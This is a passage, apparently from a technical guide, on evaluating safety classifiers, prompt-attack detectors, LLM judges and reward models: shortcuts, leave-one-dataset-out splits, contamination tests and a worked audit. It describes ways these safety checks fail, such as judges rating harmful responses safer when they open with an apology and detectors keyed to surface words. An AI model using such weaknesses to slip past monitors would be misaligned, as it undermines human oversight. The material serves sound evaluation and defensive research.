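A rough calculation shows how much label noise can widen the gap between development and holdout scores. Suppose each annotator mislabels a yes-or-no item at random with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 95% agreement on the development set implies an e of 2.6%, and 85% agreement on the holdout implies 8.2%. If each reference label comes from one annotator, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 90% scores 88.0% on the development set and 83.5% on the holdout. The extra label noise therefore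 accounts for about 4.5 points of any gap. Ambiguous items may also be harder for the evaluator, which would widen the gap further.

Stable human agreement doesn't show that the holdout is equally hard for a machine, though. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, people labelled the stories almost exactly as they had labelled the originals, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate on harmful ones rose by 24 points. In the audit of attack outputs, a check of 90 human labels found 95% agreement on responses where the judges performed near chance. A tester who measured difficulty only by human agreement would have suspected a leak in both cases.

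High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a mismatch in definitions. Two annotators with the same instructions may agree perfectly that a plainly harmful request is a positive item, and ProtectAI v2 will still classify it as benign. It helps to have annotators label a shuffled mix of development and holdout items, using one set of instructions and without knowing which set each item came from. If their labels match the development set's labels much more often than the holdout's, the two sets probably use different definitions, or one has more labelling errors.

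## Why a random holdout can hide dataset shortcuts

Builders of safety classifiers often pool several public datasets, shuffle the items and set some aside as a holdout. Shuffling makes the training set and holdout comparable, but it also puts items from every source, template and author in both. A classifier that has learned to predict labels by recognising the source will do similarly well on both sets, but badly on prompts from new sources.

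### What a random split shares

Suppose a builder writes five variants of each seed prompt and randomly assigns 20% of the items to the holdout. For any holdout item, the chance that at least one of the other four variants is in the development set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A source dataset with hundreds of items will almost certainly have some in both sets. This overlap matters even if no item appears twice, because the classifier can learn a source's formatting, stock phrases and labelling habits from the development items.

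These habits become shortcuts when they predict the label, and single words can be enough. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), ProtectAI v2 rejected 53.9% of a set of benign prompts that contained words typical of attacks, but only 23.8% of the same prompts without those words.

### Datasets with only one label

Shortcuts are easiest to learn when a dataset is entirely harmful or entirely benign, because recognising the source is then enough to predict the label. Fomin tested prompt-attack detectors on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin usually counts two of the datasets as one, because both contain attempts to extract the same password from a model, which leaves 17. Six of the 17 are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, and these eleven supply 61% of the prompts.

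Suppose a classifier could identify only which dataset a prompt came from, and always predicted that dataset's more common label. It would be right on about 90% of the prompts, based on the dataset sizes and label shares that Fomin lists. If it used each dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, its AUC would be about 0.97, even though it has not learned to recognize attacks.

A classifier can also easily identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one on a language model's internal features, and it was correct 96.6% of the time in cross-validation, compared with about 14% for always predicting the largest dataset.

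### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes this advantage by keeping each dataset whole:

1. Set aside one dataset, D_i.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Score it on D_i.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.
5. Report the score for each dataset, and pool all the predictions for an overall AUC.

In symbols, LODO_i = Metric(f_{−i}, D_i), where f_{−i} is the classifier trained without D_i. Researchers in other fields used the same procedure with larger units, called domains, before Fomin applied it to datasets of prompt attacks.

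The classifiers in the study are linear probes. A probe is a simple model, here a logistic regression, that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it reads a prompt. The language model stays unchanged.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four random fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, in rotation. It was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Comparing these two scores would not have revealed the drop to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which tests the probe on a dataset excluded from training.

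| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs printed for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points.) For the Llama probe, Fomin also compares accuracy on the six official test sets with accuracy under LODO:

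| Dataset | Official test set | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of prompts, so part of any gap between them could reflect differences in the prompts. For mosscap, for example, the official test set has 27,728 prompts and the LODO set has 10,114. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, and its 2.5-point gap is smaller than one standard error.

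Datasets with one label don't fully explain the gap between cross-validation and LODO, which averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets. Fomin leaves out the sixth, BIPIA, because it is 95% malicious. A mixed dataset can contain shortcuts too, for instance if its malicious and benign prompts come from different templates.

### Other reasons for a low LODO score

A probe can fail on a new dataset because it relied on shortcuts or because the attacks are new to it. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation doesn't separate these causes. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, leaving out that dataset removes every example of that kind from training. The datasets may also define "malicious" differently, which would lower the score even without shortcuts or new attacks.

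One way to separate these explanations is to add training examples of the same kind of attack from another source. If the score on the left-out dataset recovers, the original training data probably had too few examples of that attack.

Fomin left whole categories of attack out of the training data. Accuracy on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench averaged 71.1% when only one of the two datasets was left out and 44.6% when both were. A good leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score can therefore depend on a similar dataset remaining in the training data.

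Duplicates can also raise LODO scores. About 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign. When one of these datasets is held out for testing, the copies in other datasets stay in the training data. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also suggests.

The probe's fixed threshold of 0.5 also lowers some scores. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA but by less than one point on jayavibhav. The threshold therefore doesn't explain jayavibhav's gap, the largest in the table. Pooled AUC has a related problem, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives lower scores than the others, the pooled AUC can fall even though each probe ranks its own prompts well.

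The results also depend heavily on the language model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation.

### Coefficient retention

To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any prompt, and each one ideally corresponds to a single concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a coefficient. If a coefficient collapses when one dataset is missing, the probe was using that feature mainly because of that dataset. The retention of feature j is

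r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the coefficient with all datasets in training and w_j^(−i) is the coefficient without dataset i.

Suppose a coefficient is 2.0 with every dataset included, 1.9 without the Enron emails and 0.1 without mosscap. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.05, so if no other dataset gives a lower ratio, the retention is 0.05. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. The Llama count would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

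Six of the 14 Llama features were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on benign ones. They would have looked useful to anyone who checked only how often they were active.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, though. Only mosscap and its small companion dataset contain password-extraction attacks, so a feature that correctly detects such attacks could lose most of its weight when mosscap is missing. Mosscap accounts for 6 of the 14 supposed shortcuts.

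Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The LODO result is good evidence that cross-validation overstated how well these probes transfer, but the cause remains uncertain.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

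Fomin then tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on the source, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the identified shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
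| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset from the activations raised accuracy on llmail, a set of email attacks, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about attacks. This makes sense if some formatting identifies both the source and the attack. A malicious instruction inside a tool's output looks different from an ordinary question, and a detector should respond partly to that difference.

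Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively, so a better version of one of them might work.

### Apologies that sway safety judges

An LLM judge can rely on shortcuts even if it wasn't trained on any of the datasets used to test it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 safety-related prompts. Three people had labelled which response in each pair was safer. The study then made five changes that should not affect safety: adding an apology at the start, adding a fake source, adding an offer of further help at the end, rewording the response at greater length, and swapping the order of the two responses.

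In the first test, the judge compared a response with a copy that contained the change, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the share of comparisons the changed copy won minus the share it lost. In the second test, the judge compared responses from two models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate shifted when they applied the change to all its responses.

| Judge | Apology, copy test | Apology, win-rate shift | Order, win-rate shift |
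|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

(In the last column, a positive number means the judge favours whichever response comes first.)

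GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the copy that opened with an apology as safer, although the harmful text that followed was the same. The effect was much smaller when the responses also differed in other ways, but a shift of 15 points could still reverse a comparison between two models. Longer wording changed win rates by at most about two points.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models, but the problem for test sets is more general. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, and 80% of the safe ones but only 10% of the unsafe ones begin with an apology. A judge that relies only on apologies will get 85% right on both the development set and a random holdout. On responses from a model that never apologises, it will get 50%.

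Measuring a judge's agreement with humans can't reveal whether it relies on apologies if apologies and labels are correlated throughout the data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed with humans more often weren't necessarily less sensitive to changes such as added apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposing biases, did better than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and the order of the responses.

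To check whether a judge relies on apologies to identify safe responses, a tester can add an apology to the unsafe responses in a holdout, or remove the apologies from the safe ones, and score the judge again. This doesn't require retraining the judge.

### A split by the wrong unit

Builders can keep whole groups of items together and still choose the wrong groups. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by medical urgency. Its data came from a generator like those that expand a few jailbreaks into thousands. The generator takes a phrase such as "I have a fever and a rash all over my body", which alone determines the label, and adds greetings, time expressions and closing lines.

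In the first version of the data, one of the holdouts kept whole "families" of items out of the training set. The project's own record of that split gave these figures:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Holdout rows | 114,321 |
| Rows with text identical to a training row | 0 |
| Families on both sides | 0 |
| Rows built on a phrase that also appears in training | 114,321 (100%) |

The two zeros were correct, but nobody read any other figures. A classifier could have done well on the whole holdout by memorising the urgency of 50 phrases.

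The second version split the data by phrase, but this wasn't enough either. Most conditions had one phrase for a patient to say and another for a relative, with the same label. For example, the two phrases for fever with a rash begin differently and have a word overlap of 0.40, far below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. By an early count, which Bayizere marks as not reproducible, a split based on the text alone would have treated the two phrases as unrelated for 60 of 61 conditions. The project fixed this by using its own record of which phrases described the same condition.

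Builders of safety data should likewise record the seed prompt, template and author of each item when they create it, because they may not be able to reconstruct these details from the text later.

### Choosing the unit of the split

A short calculation shows which items to keep together. Let s be the share of holdout items that belong to a group also present in the development set, such as a source or a template. Let u be the same share among the items the evaluator will meet in use. Let a_seen be the evaluator's accuracy on new items from familiar groups, and a_new its accuracy on items from unfamiliar ones. Then

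holdout accuracy = s × a_seen + (1 − s) × a_new

accuracy in use = u × a_seen + (1 − u) × a_new

and the holdout overstates accuracy in use by

(s − u) × (a_seen − a_new)

With a random split, s is close to 1. The development set also consists of familiar groups, so the gap between the two sets stays near zero however low a_new is. The error disappears if s equals u or if familiarity does not affect accuracy.

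Items should therefore stay on the same side of the split if they share something that helps predict the label and that items in real use won't share with the development set.

The strictest split isn't always the right choice. The Llama probe's accuracy on jayavibhav was 94.5% with the dataset in training and 69.1% without it. If half of a service's traffic resembled the training sources, the expected accuracy would be about 82%. A random holdout would overstate that by almost 13 points, and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation would understate it by the same amount.

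| What items share | When to keep them together |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt, including its paraphrases and translations | Almost always, since the label usually belongs to the seed |
| Jailbreak template | If attackers will use new templates |
| Source dataset | If deployment traffic comes from elsewhere |
| Model that wrote the responses | If the judge or reward model will grade newer models |
| Annotators | If other people will set the standard in use |

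Keeping all variants of a seed prompt on the same side of a split may not be enough to expose shortcuts. Shire and Kim (2026) split their prompt-injection data this way in *PIDS-Bench*, and one of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on the holdout but flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts from other public sources. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks almost eliminated false positives on test prompts written in the same style, but left many on the outside prompts. Shire and Kim chose outside prompts on security-related topics, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The holdout didn't reveal the problem because its benign prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

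### When groups overlap

Jailbreaks often combine a harmful request with a template, and both can recur across a dataset. Splitting by request leaves the same templates in the training and test sets, while splitting by template leaves the same requests in both. If every template appears with every request, keeping together all prompts that share either one would put the whole dataset in one group.

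The tester can hold out some of each instead. With 10 templates and 100 requests, there are 1,000 prompts. Holding out two templates and 20 requests divides them as follows:

| | 80 familiar requests | 20 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 familiar templates | 640 (development set) | 160 |
| 2 new templates | 160 | 40 |

A performance drop only on the new templates suggests that the classifier depends on familiar templates, while a drop only on the new requests suggests that it has learned particular topics or wordings. The 40 prompts that combine a new template with a new request are the strictest test, but they are a small sample.

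### Split by source without retraining

LODO requires training a new classifier for each held-out dataset. This takes minutes with a logistic regression, but could take far too much compute with a large fine-tuned model. An outside tester usually can't retrain the evaluator, but can still apply LODO by choosing the judge's prompt or the classifier's threshold on all datasets but one and checking that choice on the dataset left out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that *Gate AI* uses LODO to test whether thresholds carry over between datasets.

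In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors so that 5% of benign prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions, would be flagged as attacks. On real users' benign prompts from ToxicChat, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 20%. A random holdout from Dolly would not have revealed this increase, because its false positive rate would have been near the intended 5%.

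### The cost of larger groups

Holding out whole sources can unbalance the classes in the test set. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four attack sources and tests them on five others. Of the test examples, 97% are jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged everything would be 97% accurate. The test set also needs benign examples from unfamiliar sources.

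Larger groups also leave fewer independent observations, for the same reason that clustered items raise the standard error. In the second version of the *KinyaMed* data, the final test set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Bayizere treats the set as nine observations and does not judge the classifier's quality.

The same caution applies to leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results. Fomin's 95% interval for the Llama probe's pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the 105,000 prompts as independent, so it is far too narrow for predicting performance on another dataset. The probe's accuracy averages 80.6% across the 17 left-out datasets but ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Even the average has a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the datasets as a random sample.

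## Testing a suspected leak directly

Even a large excess gap can have causes other than leakage. A tester can check for a leak by changing one thing, such as the training data, the item wording or the labels, and measuring the effect on the score.

| Test | If the development set leaked | If the holdout is only harder |
|---|---|---|
| Score overlapping and non-overlapping development items separately | The suspect does better on the overlapping ones, and clean reference evaluators don't | Suspect and references show the same difference |
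| Retrain without the overlap | The score falls on the overlapping items | The score stays the same |
| Plant known items in training | The planted items gain enough to explain the gap | They may gain too little to explain it |
| Reword items and keep the label | The score falls more on the development set than on the holdout | It falls about equally on both |
| Make small edits that reverse the label | The evaluator keeps its old verdict more often on development items | It does so about equally often on both |
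| Relabel both sets blind | The gap shrinks if the labels were contaminated | The gap stays |

### Scoring the overlap separately

The tester can score development items that have a match in the training data separately from those that don't, as Oblakov and colleagues did when they rescored their classifier. Here too, the matched items may be easier or harder than the rest, which would skew the comparison.

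*JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting security flaws in Java code, shows how splitting test items by date can mislead. It counts a flaw published before a model's training cutoff as possibly seen, and a later one as clean. For the most capable models, up to 59% of the items were possibly seen. On a sample of 200 items, the four strongest models all did better on the clean ones, the opposite of what memorisation should produce. This is probably because the older flaws were harder. Memorisation may still have helped on them, but the split can't show whether it did.

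*Gaperon* (2025) had a similar problem with HellaSwag. It scored WikiHow items separately, including those with a match in pretraining data. OLMo-2 seemed to gain slightly from exact matches, but larger models might be better at WikiHow items anyway.

As with the excess gap, the tester can use a clean reference evaluator as a baseline. If it also scores 3 points higher on the overlapping items, the tester can subtract those 3 points from the suspect's difference.

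The part without matches may also contain leaked items, such as the paraphrases that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls semantic duplicates. The paper also discusses gains on benchmark items after training on duplicates of other items. Both effects raise the score on the supposedly clean part, so split scoring underestimates the leak. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* proposes a filter that controls the proportion of contaminated items among those it keeps as clean.

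### The BenchGuard experiments

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that classify software vulnerabilities, a field where training and test records often come from the same public databases. One layer of its framework checks training records for near-duplicates, boilerplate and similarity to the evaluation data, then reweights them. The other applies statistical tests to a model's outputs to find results that don't fit genuine reasoning at the observed accuracy.

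In five coordinated experiments, Mahmud and colleagues found that overlap between training and evaluation records raised scores, and that the inflation disappeared on records that didn't overlap. They attribute the inflation to leakage because a model that had become better at finding vulnerabilities should have improved on both kinds of record. Unusually easy overlapping records could produce a similar pattern, so the team's controlled injection experiment, which separated the inflation into two mechanisms, is important additional evidence.

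They also report that a classical pipeline with well-governed data beat an ensemble of five neural encoders by more than 13 percentage points. This comparison changes the type of model, so the gap does not estimate the leak's effect. The experiments tested vulnerability classifiers, not LLM judges, reward models or safety classifiers.

### Retraining without the overlap

Retraining is a more direct test because the evaluation items stay the same. The builder trains one version on the original data and another on the same data with the overlapping items replaced by similar clean ones, which keeps the amount of training data constant. Both versions must start from a model that has not trained on the overlapping items.

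*StepGuard* (2026) did a version of this for a guardrail model that checks the individual steps of an AI agent. For each test example, an embedding search found the most similar training example by comparing the user's instructions, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the two together. The instructions overlapped little, but the tool descriptions were more alike. A model retrained on filtered data did not get systematically worse, so overlapping tool descriptions probably don't explain the original model's performance.

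A result like this, or like the Skywork retraining, is only informative if random variation between training runs is small. If scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a real 2-point inflation could easily go unnoticed. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6 points.

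The test also fails if paraphrases of the removed items remain in the training data, or if the leak occurred during pretraining, which few builders can repeat.

### Planting known items

A tester can also create a leak on purpose by adding randomly chosen benchmark items to the training data a known number of times. The tester then compares the model's accuracy on those items with its accuracy on the rest. Random selection makes the two groups equally difficult on average, so a large difference in accuracy must come from the leak.

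Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* with a mix of seven benchmarks. They held out 10,000 questions and planted others in the training data between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicates, because a planted question could otherwise reveal the answer to a held-out one. The table shows results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount suggested in the Chinchilla scaling study.

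| Model size (parameters) | Holdout accuracy | Gain from 4 copies (points) | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

(The paper's description of the method gives 36 copies instead of 32.)

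For the largest model, the effect per copy falls from 3.9 points with 4 copies to 2.5 with 12 and 0.3 with 144, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A tester therefore can't estimate a leak's effect by multiplying the number of copies by a fixed number of points.

Longer training on other text greatly reduced the effect. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data, 12 copies no longer made a measurable difference. Bordt and colleagues also inserted benchmark items four times into the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

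*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the planting experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Planting four copies raised the score by about 1 point, and planting 144 copies raised it by 19.

### The Contamination Paradox

The same four copies can add 15.6 points to one model and 1 point to another of about the same size. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025) attributes this difference to a model's capacity to memorise (its number of parameters) and its incentive to do so (how much memorising the test data reduces its training loss). It relates benchmark performance to a "dose", the proportion of the training tokens that come from the benchmark.

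The experiments by Bordt and colleagues indicate how small a share of the training data leaked questions can be. Planting one copy of 10,000 questions in the training data of their 774-million-parameter model adds about 0.5 million tokens to 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. Four copies add 0.013%. If the same model trained on seven times as much text, the four copies would make up only 0.002%, and memorising them would reduce the overall loss much less.

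The effect of a leak depends on when it occurs in training as well as on the dose. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes research on machine translation in which the effect of early leaks faded and late leaks left a larger gap. Leaks spread throughout training had the most lasting effect.

How much contamination raises scores also depends on the task. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set (5,000 competition problems) to the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores, and about 100 copies brought them close to the ceiling. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model about as large as the biggest of these, trained on a similar amount of text, gained 11 points from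 four copies. Their benchmarks only required the model to prefer the right answer to a few wrong ones, while MATH requires a whole solution. Judges and safety classifiers usually choose between a few labels, so their results are probably closer to those of Bordt and colleagues.

None of these experiments tested LLM judges, reward models or safety classifiers. The small effects in long pretraining runs do not show that a leak in a classifier's fine-tuning data is harmless. If 600 of 30,000 fine-tuning examples are test items, they make up 2% of the set, and there may be no later training to make the model forget them. *Gaperon* reports that leaking whole test sets late in training substantially affected its models' final scores.

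Further training can also change the effect of an earlier leak. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) planted test items in Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 models. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were better at the leaked mathematics and coding benchmarks but not at related ones. On mathematics, the advantage from the leak grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning, but shrank, and even became negative, after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Testers should therefore run these tests on the finished evaluator, not just on the model it started from.

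### Rewording items

If an evaluator has memorised the exact text of an item, rewording should lower its accuracy. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models with almost perfect scores on MATH scored 0.04% or less on problems with new wording or new numbers. But these small models could solve almost nothing without the leak. A competent judge would still get many reworded items right through ability, and some of what it had memorised would carry over to paraphrases, as the ConStat experiments showed.

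An evaluator can also lose accuracy because it is sensitive to wording in general. *reWordBench* (2025) tested seven leading reward models on transformed versions of RewardBench items, and their accuracy fell substantially. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 transformations in reWordBench, all designed to preserve meaning. Some of these reward models may have trained on RewardBench prompts, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that they did.

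The tester should therefore reword both sets in the same way and compare the drops:

excess drop = (development score − reworded development score) − (holdout score − reworded holdout score)

If rewording the items lowers a judge's score from 92% to 85% on the development set and from 84% to 81% on the holdout, the excess drop on the development set is 4 points. The 3-point drop on the holdout is an estimate of the judge's general sensitivity to wording. People need to check that the reworded items still have the same labels, and clean reference evaluators can show whether rewording made one set harder than the other.

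A change of format can have a similar effect. *Hubble* (2025) planted some test items in multiple-choice format and then tested the models in a fill-in format. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies increased.

### Reversing the label with a small edit

A tester can check whether an evaluator has learned an item's label by making a small edit that reverses the correct label. "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" is harmful, but changing "my neighbour's flat" to "my own flat" makes it harmless. A safety classifier that memorised the original with its label may call both versions unsafe. For a reward model, the tester can change the correct answer in the chosen response from 100 °C to 80 °C and the wrong answer in the rejected response from 90 °C to 100 °C, so that the rejected response becomes the correct one.

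The tester counts how often the evaluator keeps its old verdict, which should happen more often on development items if those leaked. If it happens equally often on both sets, the evaluator may be relying on a shortcut, such as treating any question about entering a flat as harmful. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) describes this problem in fine-tuned vulnerability detectors, which can score well by associating certain kinds of code with vulnerabilities. Such a detector could easily keep flagging a function after someone has fixed it, even if it had never trained on that function.

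The comparison fails if a shortcut is more common in one set than in the other. Edits can also make an item ambiguous, so annotators should confirm the new labels before the tester scores anything.

### Blind relabelling

Rewording and edits test what the evaluator learned from items. To find out whether the reference labels themselves favour the evaluator, the tester needs new labels:

1. Draw random samples from the development set and the holdout, and shuffle them together.
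2. Give annotators one set of written instructions. Don't show them the old labels, any model's verdict or which set an item came from.
3. Have at least two people label each item independently, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Score the evaluator on both samples against the new labels.

In the earlier example, some development labels were copies of judge A's verdicts. Correct new labels would lower A's development score from 86% to 80% and raise judge B's from 76.4% to 80%, closing both gaps.

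If the new annotators make random mistakes on 5% of items, A scores 77% on both sets. Its gap is still zero, because the errors affect the two sets equally.

Blind relabelling fails if the annotators share a bias with the evaluator or if the instructions don't match the intended policy. It also can't show how an evaluator came to agree with wrong labels, because a classifier that trained on the development set would agree with them too. If the leaked labels were correct, relabelling leaves the gap unchanged, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that the holdout is harder.

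### Tests for memorised text

Some tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of a text to check for signs of memorisation. The simplest uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, and the Zlib ratio adjusts for how easily ordinary software can compress the text.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a test called CoDeC that adds context instead:

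1. Calculate the model's average log-probability for the tokens of an item.
2. Put one or more other items from the same dataset in front of it and calculate the average again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ.
4. Repeat this for every item. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative.

Examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help the model predict the next item, so Δ is positive. If the average rises from −2.1 to −1.8, for example, Δ is +0.3. If the model has memorised the dataset, the examples add little information and may disrupt its recall, so Δ can be negative, as when the average falls from −0.9 to −1.2 and Δ is −0.3. The score is the percentage of items with a negative Δ, so 85 out of 100 items gives a score of 85%.

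Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models whose training data is known. The AUCs below measure how well each test ranks whole datasets seen in training above unseen ones.

| Test | AUC across all models |
|---|---|
| CoDeC | 99.9% |
| Zlib ratio | 89.6% |
| Min-K% | 78.5% |
| Loss | 75.7% |

The unseen datasets were newer than the models, so differences in content may have made them easier to separate from the training data. But CoDeC scores also rose above 90% when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on chosen datasets, which is better evidence that the test responds to training.

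They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

CoDeC can't identify which items leaked. A model fine-tuned on part of the knowledge benchmark MMLU also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never trained on. If a builder randomly splits a dataset and trains only on the development half, CoDeC may therefore flag the holdout too. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which many commercial judges and some classifiers don't provide.

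Tests for individual items are less reliable. In the *Hubble* experiments, they detected planted items more reliably as the number of copies increased, but a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. A leak can therefore raise the score and still be hard to detect. An exact completion also doesn't prove a leak. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated an experiment in which a model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared in that form in its training data.

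None of these tests can show whether the model learned the label. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark texts with and without their answers. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and used four datasets, including the sentiment-classification test SST-2 (*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, 2024). The texts with answers significantly improved performance, but the texts alone did not have the same effect. A positive CoDeC result for a safety classifier should therefore be followed by a test that involves labels, such as label-reversing edits.

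### An example audit

Suppose a safety classifier scores 93% on 600 development items and 84% on 400 holdout items. Half the items in each set are harmful, and the builders fixed the threshold in advance. The gap is 9 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Three reference classifiers that did not train on the development items score 3 points lower on the holdout items on average, which leaves an excess gap of 6 points.

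The auditor searches the suspect's fine-tuning data and finds matches for 240 of the development items, with the same labels, and none for the holdout. The auditor then scores the parts separately:

| Items | Number | Suspect | References (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, overlapping | 240 | 98.8% | 88.0% |
| Development, no match found | 360 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Holdout | 400 | 84.0% | 84.4% |

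The suspect model scores 9.6 points higher on the overlapping development items than on the others, while the reference models score 1 point higher. The difference between these two gaps is 8.6 points, with a standard error of about 2. Since 40% of the development items overlap, this difference would raise the suspect model's overall development score by about 3.4 points.

The fine-tuning data may only have taught the suspect model more about the topics of those 240 items. To check this, the auditor picks 100 overlapping and 100 non-overlapping development items that the model got right, and edits each one slightly so that its correct label reverses. Two annotators confirm the new labels without seeing the old ones or any verdicts.

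The suspect model gets 61 of the edited overlapping items right and 80 of the others, a difference of 19 points with a standard error of 6.3. The reference models average 81 and 80. The suspect model kept its old verdict on 39 of the overlapping items, although better knowledge of the topics should have helped it with the edited items too.

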